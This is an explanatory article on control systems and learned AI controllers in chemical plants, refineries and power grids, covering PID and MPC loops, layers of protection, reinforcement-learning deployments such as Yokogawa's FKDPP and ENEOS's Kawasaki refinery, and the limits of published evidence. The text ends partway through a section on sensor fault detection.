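# The safety of AI controllers in chemical plants, power grids and other continuous processes

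## What does a controller do in a chemical plant or a power grid?

A continuous process is production or supply that runs without a break, so material or energy keeps flowing even while someone is deciding what to do. Oil refineries, large chemical plants, dairies, waterworks and power grids are examples, and they run mostly under automatic control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and voltages. Controllers, most of them small pieces of software, compare these readings with target values and adjust valves, pumps and switches to correct any difference. Engineers call all this equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology.

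Automatic control developed alongside these plants. Around 1920, the first large ammonia works and refineries had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical (Skogestad, 2023, *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*). Skogestad, a chemical engineer, teaches students that control means actively adjusting what one can to counteract what one cannot adjust, so that measured quantities stay near their targets.

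### One loop

A tank in the middle of a plant, for example, receives liquid from the unit upstream and drains through a valve at the bottom. The tank must not overflow, and it must not run dry, because that could damage the pump downstream. The operators want the level at two metres, which is the setpoint. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to the controller. The controller uses the difference between the reading and the setpoint to compute a valve opening, which it sends to the actuator, the motor or air-driven piston that moves the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. The inflow is the disturbance, because it changes the level and this controller cannot control it.

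The controller adjusts the valve according to the measured level, and the valve changes that level, so the loop is closed. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes this from open-loop operation, in which fixed settings determine the output, and from manual mode, in which people control the process entirely. A program that reads the same level but only recommends a valve setting for a person to enter is not in closed loop.

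What rule should turn the error into a valve opening? The earliest controllers switched fully on or fully off, and the process swung back and forth. A proportional controller is gentler: the higher the level above the setpoint, the wider the valve. Suppose the valve passes 10 cubic metres an hour at the setpoint and 10 more for every metre above it. If the inflow rises to 12, the level climbs until the outflow is also 12. That happens 20 centimetres too high, and there the level stays, since nothing in the rule brings it back. Engineers in the 1920s corrected this leftover error by hand. Later they added a term that accumulates the error over time and keeps moving the valve until the error is gone, and another that responds to how fast the level is changing. Together these make the proportional-integral-derivative, or PID, controller:

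valve opening = base value + K × [ e + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d × de/dt ]

Here e is the level minus the setpoint, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are numbers that an engineer tunes. The loop is sluggish if K is too small and oscillates if K is too large. Nothing in the formula describes the tank, which is a large part of its appeal. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), estimates that there are 5 billion PID loops worldwide. The article likens feedback to driving by the rear-view mirror, because the correction comes only after the error. Feedforward control helps by measuring the inflow and moving the valve before the level responds, but it requires knowing in advance how the process will react.

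A power grid has the same kind of loop. Generation corresponds to the inflow and consumption to the outflow. The frequency of the alternating current corresponds to the level, and it falls when consumption exceeds generation. In NIST's example of a control system for widely spread equipment like a grid's, the control centre polls its remote stations at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed.

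### From loops to a whole plant

A refinery has hundreds of control loops, and they disturb one another. Sending more steam to a distillation column changes its pressure, its product and the flow to the next unit. So the plant needs something that chooses the setpoints of many loops together.

Model predictive control (MPC) does this with a model of how each adjustment will affect each measured quantity over the period ahead. At every step it searches for the series of moves with the lowest total cost, in the simplest form

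J = Σ [ Q × (forecast − setpoint)² + R × (change in the move)² ]

where the sum runs over the coming time steps, and Q and R are weights that trade accuracy against violent adjustment. The search must respect stated limits, such as a maximum pressure or the fact that a valve cannot open beyond 100 percent. The controller then makes only the first move of the series, takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again. Its moves are usually setpoints for the PID loops underneath.

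MPC is more widespread in some industries than in others. IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes it as a standard in various industries since the 1980s. In *Plantwide process control*, a set of lecture slides from 2025, Skogestad agrees about refineries and petrochemical plants but reports much slower uptake elsewhere, where engineers still use PID controllers linked through simple elements, such as one that keeps two flows in a fixed ratio or one that picks the more urgent of two demands. Skogestad adds that MPC is far from replacing PID.

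A further layer, real-time optimisation, may sit above MPC. It calculates the targets that minimise the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the products, and passes them down to MPC. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* explains that the calculation has to be repeated because the best operating point changes with prices, disturbances and the available equipment. According to Skogestad, industrial plants usually have no such layer, and people set the economic targets themselves or engineers build them into the control layer.

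A single large optimiser could in theory do better than this stack. Skogestad advises against it because it would need a detailed dynamic model of the whole system, run slowly and be expensive to maintain. Separate layers work because they run at different speeds. The PID loops settle within seconds or minutes, so the process has already reached the old setpoint by the time the layer above issues a new one. If the speeds are too close, the layers start to interfere with each other.

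### Alarms, trips and relief valves

The layers described so far exist mainly to make product at a profit, while a separate set, beginning with the operator, exists to stop accidents. Alarms alert the operator to an upset, an abnormal condition that ordinary control may not correct. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one time in a hundred.

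The next component is the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches, and it does not optimise the process. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. A related device, the interlock, blocks a dangerous action before a person or machine can carry it out. Designers commonly use valves that are held open by power and closed by a spring, so a loss of power also produces the safe state.

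The relief valve needs no signal. A spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring, and it closes again when the pressure falls. According to Automation Forum's *Safety measures for a control system*, the engineer still has to decide where the escaping material goes, since steam can go into the air but hydrocarbons may have to go to a burner.

Plants stack these defences because each one reduces how often an excursion gets past them all. HSE does not let anyone claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, which is about one in eleven years of running. At that rate, if the operator misses one such failure in ten, an excursion gets past both about once in 110 years. A safety instrumented system that fails on one demand in a hundred lengthens the interval to about 11,000 years. These figures hold only if the defences fail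 independently. A fault in a shared sensor, power supply or cable can disable two at once, which is why HSE wants protection sufficiently separate from control. It also has plants count a control system's failure as a possible cause of an accident, and never count that system as protection against the same accident, whether it is a PID loop or a neural network.

| Layer | Typical pace | What it can overrule |
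|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Opens at a preset pressure | Everything; it takes no orders |
| Safety instrumented system | Seconds or less | Operators and all controllers |
| Operator with alarms | Minutes | All controllers |
| Plant-wide optimisation | Hours to a day | Setpoints of MPC |
| MPC | Minutes | Setpoints of PID loops |
| PID loop | Seconds or less | Nothing; it moves the valve |

People can defeat this order of safeguards. AIChE (2019) describes a plant where staff had put the pressure control in manual, bypassed the high-pressure interlock and disabled the relief valves because they leaked. They were trying to push a slurry through the pipes before it solidified. The vessel ruptured and 29 people were hurt. The site routinely switched off safeguards to keep production going, so very few of its several layers of protection were working that day.

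### Why the process cannot wait

NIST warns that restarting a faulty system, as someone would a web server, is usually not acceptable in operational technology, where staff often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Batch production is more forgiving, since the material can often sit for a while between steps. In a continuous process, the feed keeps arriving while the controller or a person works out what is wrong.

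Many plants also feed material back to an earlier stage. A reactor seldom converts all its raw material, so a distillation column separates the remainder and a recycle stream returns it to the reactor. A disturbance can travel the same way and come back to where it started. The effect can be startlingly large. In an idealised plant, let fresh feed enter at rate F, let the reactor be able to convert at most C, and let the column separate perfectly. For a simple reaction in a reactor of fixed volume, the recycle flow is then

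recycle = F² / (C − F)

With C at 100 and F at 80, the recycle is 320. Raising the feed by 5 percent, to 84, increases the recycle by 38 percent, to 441. The textbook *Process Control* calls this the snowball effect and suggests holding the flow of one stream in the recycle loop constant to prevent it. Recycle can also slow the whole plant's response, so the effects of a control action may appear hours later, mixed with those of every action since. This makes it hard for a person or a learning algorithm to tell which action caused which effect.

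Stopping the process is often the right response to trouble, but it carries its own hazards. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry finding that process safety incidents are five times as frequent during startup as in normal operation. That figure rests on loss data from 1992, but a 2010 study of refining had a similar result, with half of the incidents occurring during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) notes that continuous plants may start up so rarely that the staff have little experience of the steps. During a startup, the staff also run many normally automatic systems by hand.

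The material inside a plant can keep heating or cooling after the plant stops, and either can cause trouble. At a Mississippi chemical works in 2002, a column that had been out of service for five weeks exploded because steam leaking through closed valves had been heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside. CSB's *Management of Change* describes a refinery that lost power for two hours and steam for ten hours more, during which the tarry oil in its pipes began to set. CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* (2022) describes an explosion during a planned shutdown. The unit handled both air and flammable hydrocarbons in connected vessels, and the safeguards for keeping them apart were missing or ineffective. The explosion injured 36 workers. More than 2,500 residents had to leave their homes, partly because flying metal could have pierced a tank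 of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The typical harms in chemical plants are fire and toxic release. In a waterworks or a dairy, the harm may be invisible, because water with too little disinfectant or milk that was a few degrees too cool during heat treatment still looks normal when it goes out. In a power grid, the harm is a blackout that spreads. NIST describes how losing a communications link could take a large generator offline, unbalance the network and black out a wide area, disrupting refineries and water treatment among other facilities.

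### Where learned controllers fit

Three newer kinds of controller can be added to this structure. A learned controller uses a control rule or process model trained on data or simulation; one runs a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while the process is running. A learned controller can also be adaptive, but many stay fixed after training. A language-model supervisor is a large language model that reads the state of the plant and proposes setpoints or procedures to the ordinary controllers below it.

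Engineers have been wary of all three. HSE treats any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and in need of its own risk assessment. Neve argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* that AI should serve as an assistant to the operator, because process control must be deterministic and modern AI is probabilistic. That is a reasonable concern about language models, whose developers usually build in some randomness. But a neural network with frozen parameters can return the same output every time for the same readings, as a fixed formula does. Testing is a harder problem. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022) observe in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems* that nobody can evaluate such a controller completely, so extreme responses may go unnoticed. They advise against letting a network retune a controller during operation where safety or timing is critical.

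Regulators and security agencies place these systems on the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial computing into levels, from the equipment up to the office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance issued by nine agencies from seven countries in December 2025, uses this model and also recommends human oversight and failsafes.

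| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
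| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of plant data |

PID loops run at Level 1, as would a learned or adaptive controller that replaced one. A learned controller that coordinates many loops, as MPC does, fits better at Level 2. A language-model supervisor is harder to place, because the agencies describe language models as typically at Levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant, while a supervisor that sends setpoints to running equipment needs access to Level 2 or 3.

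## How do learned controllers work, and where are they already in use?

Learned controllers mostly do work that PID and MPC left to people. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature*, Hiroshi Tanoguchi, an executive at the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, estimated that 50 to 70 percent of a plant's control points run without manual intervention. He based this on customers' impressions because he knew of no accurate survey. At the remaining points, experienced operators adjust valves and setpoints by judgement, often around the clock, and plant owners worry about who will do this when those operators retire.

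How much harm a learned controller can do depends on where its output goes. Yokogawa (2022) describes three arrangements. The AI can suggest target values for an operator to accept or reject, enter setpoints into the existing PID loops or MPC in the operator's place, or set the valve opening itself. An operator can catch a bad suggestion before it affects the process, but a bad valve opening takes effect at once, leaving only the plant's alarms, trips and relief valves to prevent or limit harm.

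### Learning to fill a tank

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train a rule for choosing actions. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a toy process that has only a temperature and a concentration. The state is the current pair of values. An action is something the controller can do, such as choosing a high coolant flow, and it does not always have the same effect. In the example, a high coolant flow lowers a medium temperature to low nine times in ten, and otherwise a disturbance leaves it at medium. After each step the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result. (The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) The rule being trained is called the policy, and it gives an action for every possible state.

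Training has to look beyond the next reward, because opening a valve wide may pay off now and flood a tank in three minutes. So the algorithm estimates a value for each state that counts later rewards too:

V(s) = max over actions of the average of [ r + γ × V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, r is the reward, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The average covers all possible random outcomes.

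*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a test of a reinforcement learning controller on a real rig that Yokogawa uses to train engineers. A pump lifts water into the top one of three tanks, from which it runs down through the second into the lowest. The controller had to keep the lowest tank 30 percent full by adjusting a single valve on the inflow to the top tank. This is awkward to do by hand because the water takes a while to reach the lowest tank.

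The state consisted of six measurements: three levels, two flows and the valve position. Every two seconds the controller chose one of five actions, which were to close the valve by 3 or 1 percentage points, leave it alone, or open it by 1 or 3. The reward was

R = 0.1 × ( 30 − | level − 30 | )

which comes to 3 points at the target and nothing for an empty tank. Each trial began with the lowest tank empty and ran for 200 steps, after which the algorithm updated its policy. Thirty trials took about four hours.

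The trained policy opened the valve fully at the start and began closing it before the water reached 30 percent. The level settled to within 5 percent of its target in 82 seconds, compared with 208 seconds for a PID controller on the same rig. The comparison slightly favors the learned policy, because the PID controller was tuned with a method from 1942 that tends to cause overshoot. Once both had settled, the PID controller was more accurate, with an average level of 29.96 percent compared with 31.36 percent for the learned policy.

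The reward formula partly explains both results. An empty tank receives no reward, so filling it quickly raises the total. But a level of 31.36 already receives 2.86 of the possible 3 points, so correcting the remaining error adds little. The learned policy also has no counterpart to the PID term that accumulates a small error until the valve moves. Bloor and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself ensure that a controller reaches its setpoint exactly or that the loop stays stable. Engineers have to add these properties or test for them.

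Takami and colleagues' controller succeeded when it took four sets of readings during each two-second step. When they ran the experiment with only one set per step, the level never settled, and its average varied widely over ten repetitions. This is probably because one reading gives the level but not whether it is rising or falling. The algorithm, tanks and reward were the same in both versions, so the choice of inputs determined whether the controller worked.

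### From one valve to many

Takamitsu Matsubara's laboratory at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed the algorithm on that rig, kernel dynamic policy programming, to train robots with many joints quickly. In 2018, Yokogawa and NAIST adapted it for plants and called the result Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP).

Dynamic policy programming limits how far the policy moves at each update. A simpler algorithm would switch to whichever action looks best so far, but after a handful of trials the best-looking action may owe its score to luck. Dynamic policy programming therefore subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the new policy and the old one. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities. The update then takes a simple form:

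new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp( η × estimated value )

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose the policy gives two valve moves an even chance, and the data from one trial put the value of the first move 1 point higher. With η at 0.5, the odds shift to 62 against 38. If the next trial shows the same advantage, they shift to 73 against 27. If it shows the opposite, they return to even. One misleading trial does limited damage, which matters when there are only thirty.

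The kernel deals with the number of possible states. The successful run on the three tanks used 24 input numbers. Dividing each into just ten bands would give 10²⁴ combinations, and no amount of training could visit them all. A kernel is a formula that scores how similar two states are, typically close to 1 for near-twins and close to 0 for states with little in common. The algorithm estimates the value of a new state from the sampled states that resemble it:

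value(s) ≈ Σ wᵢ × k(s, sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are sampled states and the algorithm fits the weights wᵢ to the data. The estimate is therefore most trustworthy near conditions that came up in training. Far from all of them, every similarity is close to zero and the formula has almost nothing to go on.

Factorisation makes a large number of possible actions manageable, as the kernel does for states. With five possible moves per valve, two valves have 25 combinations, and thirteen have more than 1.2 billion. FKDPP scores each valve's moves separately, so it needs to score only 65 moves for thirteen valves. Separate scores could in principle miss pairs of moves that are good only together.

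Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close relative of FKDPP that uses a faster approximation of the kernel. They used a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate monomer, an ingredient of glues and paints. Although the algorithm started without a model of the process, it learned a stable policy that, in simulation, increased production and performed comparably to an advanced model-based controller.

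Engineers still have to write the reward, which Matsubara calls the key to the method. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, explained in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that the company builds in penalties that grow as the process moves away from the desired region. These penalties discourage bad states but don't rule them out, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Bloor and colleagues similarly object that the usual mathematics for adding limits to reinforcement learning keeps the process within them only on average, which is typically not enough for an engineering system.

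The learning may take only thirty trials, but Gopalakrishnan estimates that a whole deployment takes one to two years, mainly because of testing. Yokogawa warns buyers of its packaged version that training does not guarantee the best control model, and that performance depends on the equipment and the quality of the data. The simulator in that package handles only one input and one output, so customers with more have to supply their own simulator.

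### Two valves in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, to purify butadiene, one of its raw materials. The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It runs on waste heat from elsewhere in the plant and on steam, which costs money. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to maintain product quality, but rain or snow can disturb it by suddenly changing the air temperature.

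The staff had tried and failed to automate two of the column's valves with the distributed control system (the computers that run the plant's ordinary loops) and with advanced process control (the layer that includes MPC), so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, says in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that the company went looking for a job like this and did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well.

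The project began in August 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The business then belonged to the chemical company JSR, which sold it to the ENEOS group in 2022. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained FKDPP on it, so its early mistakes did not affect the plant. They then compared the policy's choices with live readings and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong. They also asked veteran operators whether the policy's instructions made sense. If the engineers could not explain a behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they trained the policy further.

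For the next six months, the AI only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed those they accepted into the control system. This exposed the policy to the real column while they could still reject a strange move, and it gave them time to get used to the AI.

On 17 January 2022 the team gave FKDPP direct control of the valves, and it ran them for 35 days (840 hours). According to Sakura, nobody had to take over and no product missed its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls from colleagues asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Staff also told Yokogawa that the AI can work both valves at once, which a person cannot do. It keeps the level within about 5 percent of the target, and they hope to narrow that to 2 percent.

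The 35-day winter trial was short for a column whose main disturbance is the weather. The longer trial that followed was more informative because it covered a seasonal temperature swing of about 40°C and daily changes in the feed. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable operation throughout and 40 percent less steam use than under manual control. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the figure does not apply to the plant's total steam use.

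The two companies made the arrangement permanent in March 2023. At Yokogawa's user conference in 2026, Sakura said the model had been in routine use for more than four years in total, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, and had caused no problems.

Yokogawa's published accounts of one of those shutdowns differ. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa reported that the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during maintenance. In the later interview with the staff, it reported that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, just after the shutdown, and described how engineers used operating data to improve it. A model that worked in the modified plant without being changed would be better evidence of robustness than a revised one. The later account also suggests that the controller is learned but not adaptive, since people build and install each new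 version and can go back to the old one if the new one performs poorly.

The plant kept these safeguards in place:

- Fixed rules limited what the AI could do.
- The control system's alarms and interlocks stayed active, as did the plant's separate safety instrumentation.
- Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional control.
- The staff had planned their response to a malfunction of the AI system.

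FKDPP took over the operators' valve adjustments, but the equipment that would shut the column down in an emergency remained. Sakura told Control Global, "The AI model was never the only safety barrier." This fits HSE's rule that a control system never counts as protection against its own failure.

The companies also checked the model against government guidelines on the reliability of AI in plant safety, and Tanoguchi cites this as a reason for customers to trust the model. The check was not fully independent, because the managers who led the project at Yokogawa and JSR had both sat on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

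Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a larger task, acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several agents work together. In this process, a liquid called an amine absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives them out of the liquid. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes the same sequence as in Yokkaichi, from a simulator through testing to direct control, with engineers adding sections of the unit in three phases. In early results, the process used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam. Cook's *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (2025) also reports about 5 percent less electricity use. These figures were published before the detailed evaluation was complete.

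### Learning the process instead of the rule

Instead of learning what to do, as FKDPP does, a controller can learn how the process behaves and use that to work out its moves afresh each time. MPC already works this way with a model that engineers supply, and a neural network can replace that model. The network takes the current readings and a candidate series of moves, and predicts the readings one step later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast. As in ordinary MPC, an optimiser uses these forecasts to search for the best series of moves.

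A neural network can represent curved relationships, whereas the usual models in MPC are linear. A linear model forecasts that doubling a move doubles its effect, which is often true only near the conditions in which engineers fitted the model. But a neural network also makes the best moves harder to find, because it may create many minima where a linear model with the usual objective function has only one, and the optimiser can stop at one that isn't the lowest.

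According to *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a 2024 survey, one of the main advantages of reinforcement learning is that most of the computation happens beforehand, so a trained policy needs very little while the plant is running. MPC has to solve its problem again at every step, and when the problem includes random disturbances it can grow too large to solve in time. But MPC is easier to correct, because if an engineer lowers the maximum pressure, the optimiser can respect the new limit at its next step. A policy trained under the old limit generally needs more training, or some outside mechanism to block moves that would break the new one.

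The largest closed-loop cases in oil refining come from ENEOS Corporation's Kawasaki refinery in Japan. ENEOS has worked on plant control with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, since 2018. In January 2023, they put an AI system in continuous control of a butadiene extraction unit, a project separate from Yokogawa's in Yokkaichi. The system uses 363 sensors for prediction, according to Asian Downstream Insights' *ENEOS and PFN begin continuous operation of AI-based autonomous petrochemical plant system*. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation* (2023) reports that the unit runs more economically and efficiently than it did under manual operation.

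A year later the partners moved on to the atmospheric distillation unit, the column where a refinery first splits crude oil into lighter and heavier products. Continuous autonomous operation began in January 2024, according to ENEOS (2024). The system monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at the same time (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists up to 930 sensors on the unit and describes both systems as in regular operation.

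The Kawasaki case shows that a learned system can run a central part of a refinery, a much larger task than controlling two valves on one column. It is weaker evidence for any particular method. Using sensor data to make a prediction is consistent with a learned process model combined with search, but also with other designs, and a headline about autonomous AI is not enough to tell which one is controlling the valves.

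Learned models can also advise operators without controlling the plant. Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium, uses them for plants whose work includes separating 1-butene from a mixture of very similar molecules. According to Evonik's description in November 2026, engineers wrote a simulation based on the physics and chemistry of the process and checked it against operating data. They ran it for more than a million scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results. The simulation was too slow to guide a running plant, but the trained models deliver a recommendation within seconds. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and decide whether to follow it.

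This order of work addresses a weakness of learning from plant records alone. A well-run plant spends most of its time in a few familiar conditions, so its records contain little about others. A simulation can fill in the rest if its physics is accurate under those other conditions, but engineers can check that directly only where they have real data.

Evonik reports using about 6 percent less steam per unit of product in the first applications, and hopes to save 9 to 18 percent in the long run. Operators traditionally purify the product more than necessary to make sure it meets its specification, and the model saves steam by showing them how much of this extra purification they can skip. The extra purification protects quality rather than safety, but optimisation often saves energy in the same way, by running a plant closer to a limit, which leaves less room for error when the model is wrong.

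### Larger models and control-room agents

Each system described so far learned from a single column, unit or process. A time-series foundation model is a large network that developers train on measurements from many sources and then adapt to a particular plant. It predicts the next readings, much as a language model predicts the next word. Developers hope that general patterns, such as how a temperature lags behind a change in heating, carry over from plant to plant, so that each new site needs less data.

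SUPCON, a Chinese maker of control systems, has such a model, called TPT, and has worked on it with the refiner Jingbo Petrochemical. *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (PR Newswire, 2026), a company announcement about coverage in Chinese state media, claims that TPT is helping Jingbo move towards AI-driven autonomous operation. That could mean anything from showing a forecast on a screen to controlling the valves, so the case adds little to what is already known about closed loops from Yokkaichi and Kawasaki.

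Honeywell, an American supplier, is using AI to assist with operators' work rather than to control valves. Its Experion Cognition platform uses AI agents, programs that pursue a task with some independence, to spot abnormal situations and help resolve them. Honeywell tried the platform in live production at the petrochemical company Borouge's complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. After trials in 2025, Borouge announced in January 2026 that the proof of concept had succeeded. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026) reports that the platform could raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, cut downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. These figures are projections from a trial, and Borouge has not presented them as savings it has made.

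Honeywell (2026) launched the platform as a product in June. In the same release, its chief of process automation said that autonomous control rooms had arrived in production, while Borouge was still assessing whether to extend the technology across its plants. The platform makes both recommendations and automated decisions, but Honeywell does not say how many of each it made at Ruwais, so it is unclear how much authority the platform had there.

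The only measured result is that the platform predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in several pilots. That could double the response time for an operator who has only minutes to deal with an upset. But the average may include upsets that came with hardly any warning, and Honeywell gives no rate of false predictions. A system that forecast an alarm every hour would predict all the real ones early, but operators would soon ignore it because so many of its forecasts would be false.

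### Beer, milk and water

There is less evidence from the food industry. Craft Bank, a brewery in Kyoto Prefecture, tested FKDPP on the fermentation of one of its beers. The algorithm produced a schedule of temperatures, and the brewers set them by hand. Yokogawa (2025) reports that fermentation took 240 hours instead of 336.

The result is useful to a brewer but is little evidence about continuous processes. Fermentation is a batch process, slow enough for people to check the beer and change their decisions over several days. A dairy's pasteuriser typically holds flowing milk at its highest temperature for only about 15 seconds, so a controller that got that temperature wrong would send a lot of milk onwards before anyone could check it.

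Yokogawa also lists water and sewage systems among the main markets for its reinforcement learning package. This shows where the company hopes to sell the package, not that any waterworks has published results from using it.

### Who is reporting

Every plant result in this account comes from a company that built the controller, uses it, or both. The trade press articles provide less independent confirmation than a reader might expect from their number, because Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the Yokkaichi project, and the interviews in Chemical Processing and Hydrocarbon Processing are with Yokogawa staff. Yokogawa engineer Go Takami also co-wrote the research papers on FKDPP and related algorithms.

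That does not make the results false. ENEOS Materials has to sell the butadiene, so it would have little reason to leave a bad controller on the column for four years. A marketing department also would not invent the staff's stories about nervous phone calls. The more serious problem is that companies announce the trials that work, so readers cannot tell from the published cases how many others the engineers abandoned, or why.

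The gains reported at Yokkaichi and Kawasaki are both relative to manual operation. Manual operation was a fair baseline at Yokkaichi, where staff had tried conventional automation and it had failed. Elsewhere, some of the gain might come from automating the task at all, and a well-designed MPC might have achieved much of it. The published figures do not separate the effect of automation from the effect of using a learned controller.

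| Site | Method | Authority | Duration | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Reinforcement learning (FKDPP) | Closed loop, two valves | 35 days in 2022; more than four years by 2026 | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
| Aramco, Fadhili gas plant | Several FKDPP agents | Closed loop | In operation by October 2025, with evaluation continuing | Yokogawa, through the trade press |
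| ENEOS, Kawasaki, butadiene unit | AI system with prediction from 363 sensors | Closed loop | Since January 2023 | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki, crude oil unit | AI system from the same developers | Closed loop, 13 valves | Since January 2024 | ENEOS and Preferred Networks |
| Evonik Oxeno, Marl and Antwerp | AI models trained on simulations | Advice | In use by November 2026 | Evonik |
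| Jingbo Petrochemical | Time-series foundation model (TPT) | "Moving towards" autonomous operation | Announced November 2026 | SUPCON |
| Borouge, Ruwais | AI agents in the control room | Advice and some automated decisions | Trials in 2025; proof of concept complete by January 2026 | Borouge and Honeywell |
| Craft Bank brewery, Kyoto Prefecture | FKDPP temperature schedule | Advice, entered by hand | 240-hour fermentation; announced September 2025 | Craft Bank and Yokogawa |

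## What must a controller notice, and how must it adapt?

The AI at Yokkaichi can correct the level in the column when rain disturbs it, but only while the level sensor works. If the sensor stuck at the target value, a controller that relied on it would not adjust the valves, even as the column flooded. An experienced operator might still notice the fault, because other readings would not fit the level it reported. Researchers call this broader understanding situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who developed the idea largely in studies of pilots, divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next.

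Endsley was describing people, but control engineering has a counterpart for each level. Perception corresponds to measurement, which covers only the places that have sensors. A language-model supervisor receives even less if the summary written for it omits any of those measurements.

Understanding corresponds to state estimation and fault diagnosis. State estimation combines a model's prediction with a measurement:

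estimate = prediction + L × (measurement − prediction)

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres holds 2 metres of water, and 2 cubic metres more flow in than out over the next hour. The model predicts a level of 2.2 metres, but the sensor reads 2.3. The measurement minus the prediction, here 10 centimetres, is the residual. The controller estimates the level by adding a fraction L of the residual to the prediction, so if L is 0.3, the estimate is 2.23 metres. The estimate moves from the model's prediction towards the sensor reading as L rises from 0 to 1. The Kalman filter, the standard method, calculates L from the typical size of the model's and the sensor's errors. Small residuals that scatter around zero are normal. A residual that keeps growing in one direction means the sensor, the model or the tank has a problem, and finding out which is called fault diagnosis.

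Foresight corresponds to prediction, which MPC does explicitly. A PID controller predicts only crudely, through the term that responds to how fast the error is changing.

Alarms and trips mostly work at the level of perception, since each compares one reading with one limit. *Risk Perception in Complex Systems* (Wen, Sajid and Arunthavanathan, 2025) compared 30 recent investigations of US chemical accidents with 30 crashes of automated vehicles. All the chemical plants detected danger by fixed rules. They combined data from different sensors very little, and most made no predictions. None of the plant systems involved used AI. The sample contains only accidents, and an investigator may have no reason to mention a forecast that worked, so the study is better evidence of how protection fails than of how most plants run.

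### Sixty missing tonnes

The simplest check on a sensor is a mass balance. Whatever enters a vessel must leave it or stay inside:

change in contents = inflow − outflow

Suppose 100 tonnes an hour enter a vessel and 80 leave, but the level reading stays at its setpoint for three hours. The contents should have grown by 3 × (100 − 80) = 60 tonnes. A PID controller on that level would not change its output, because its error is zero.

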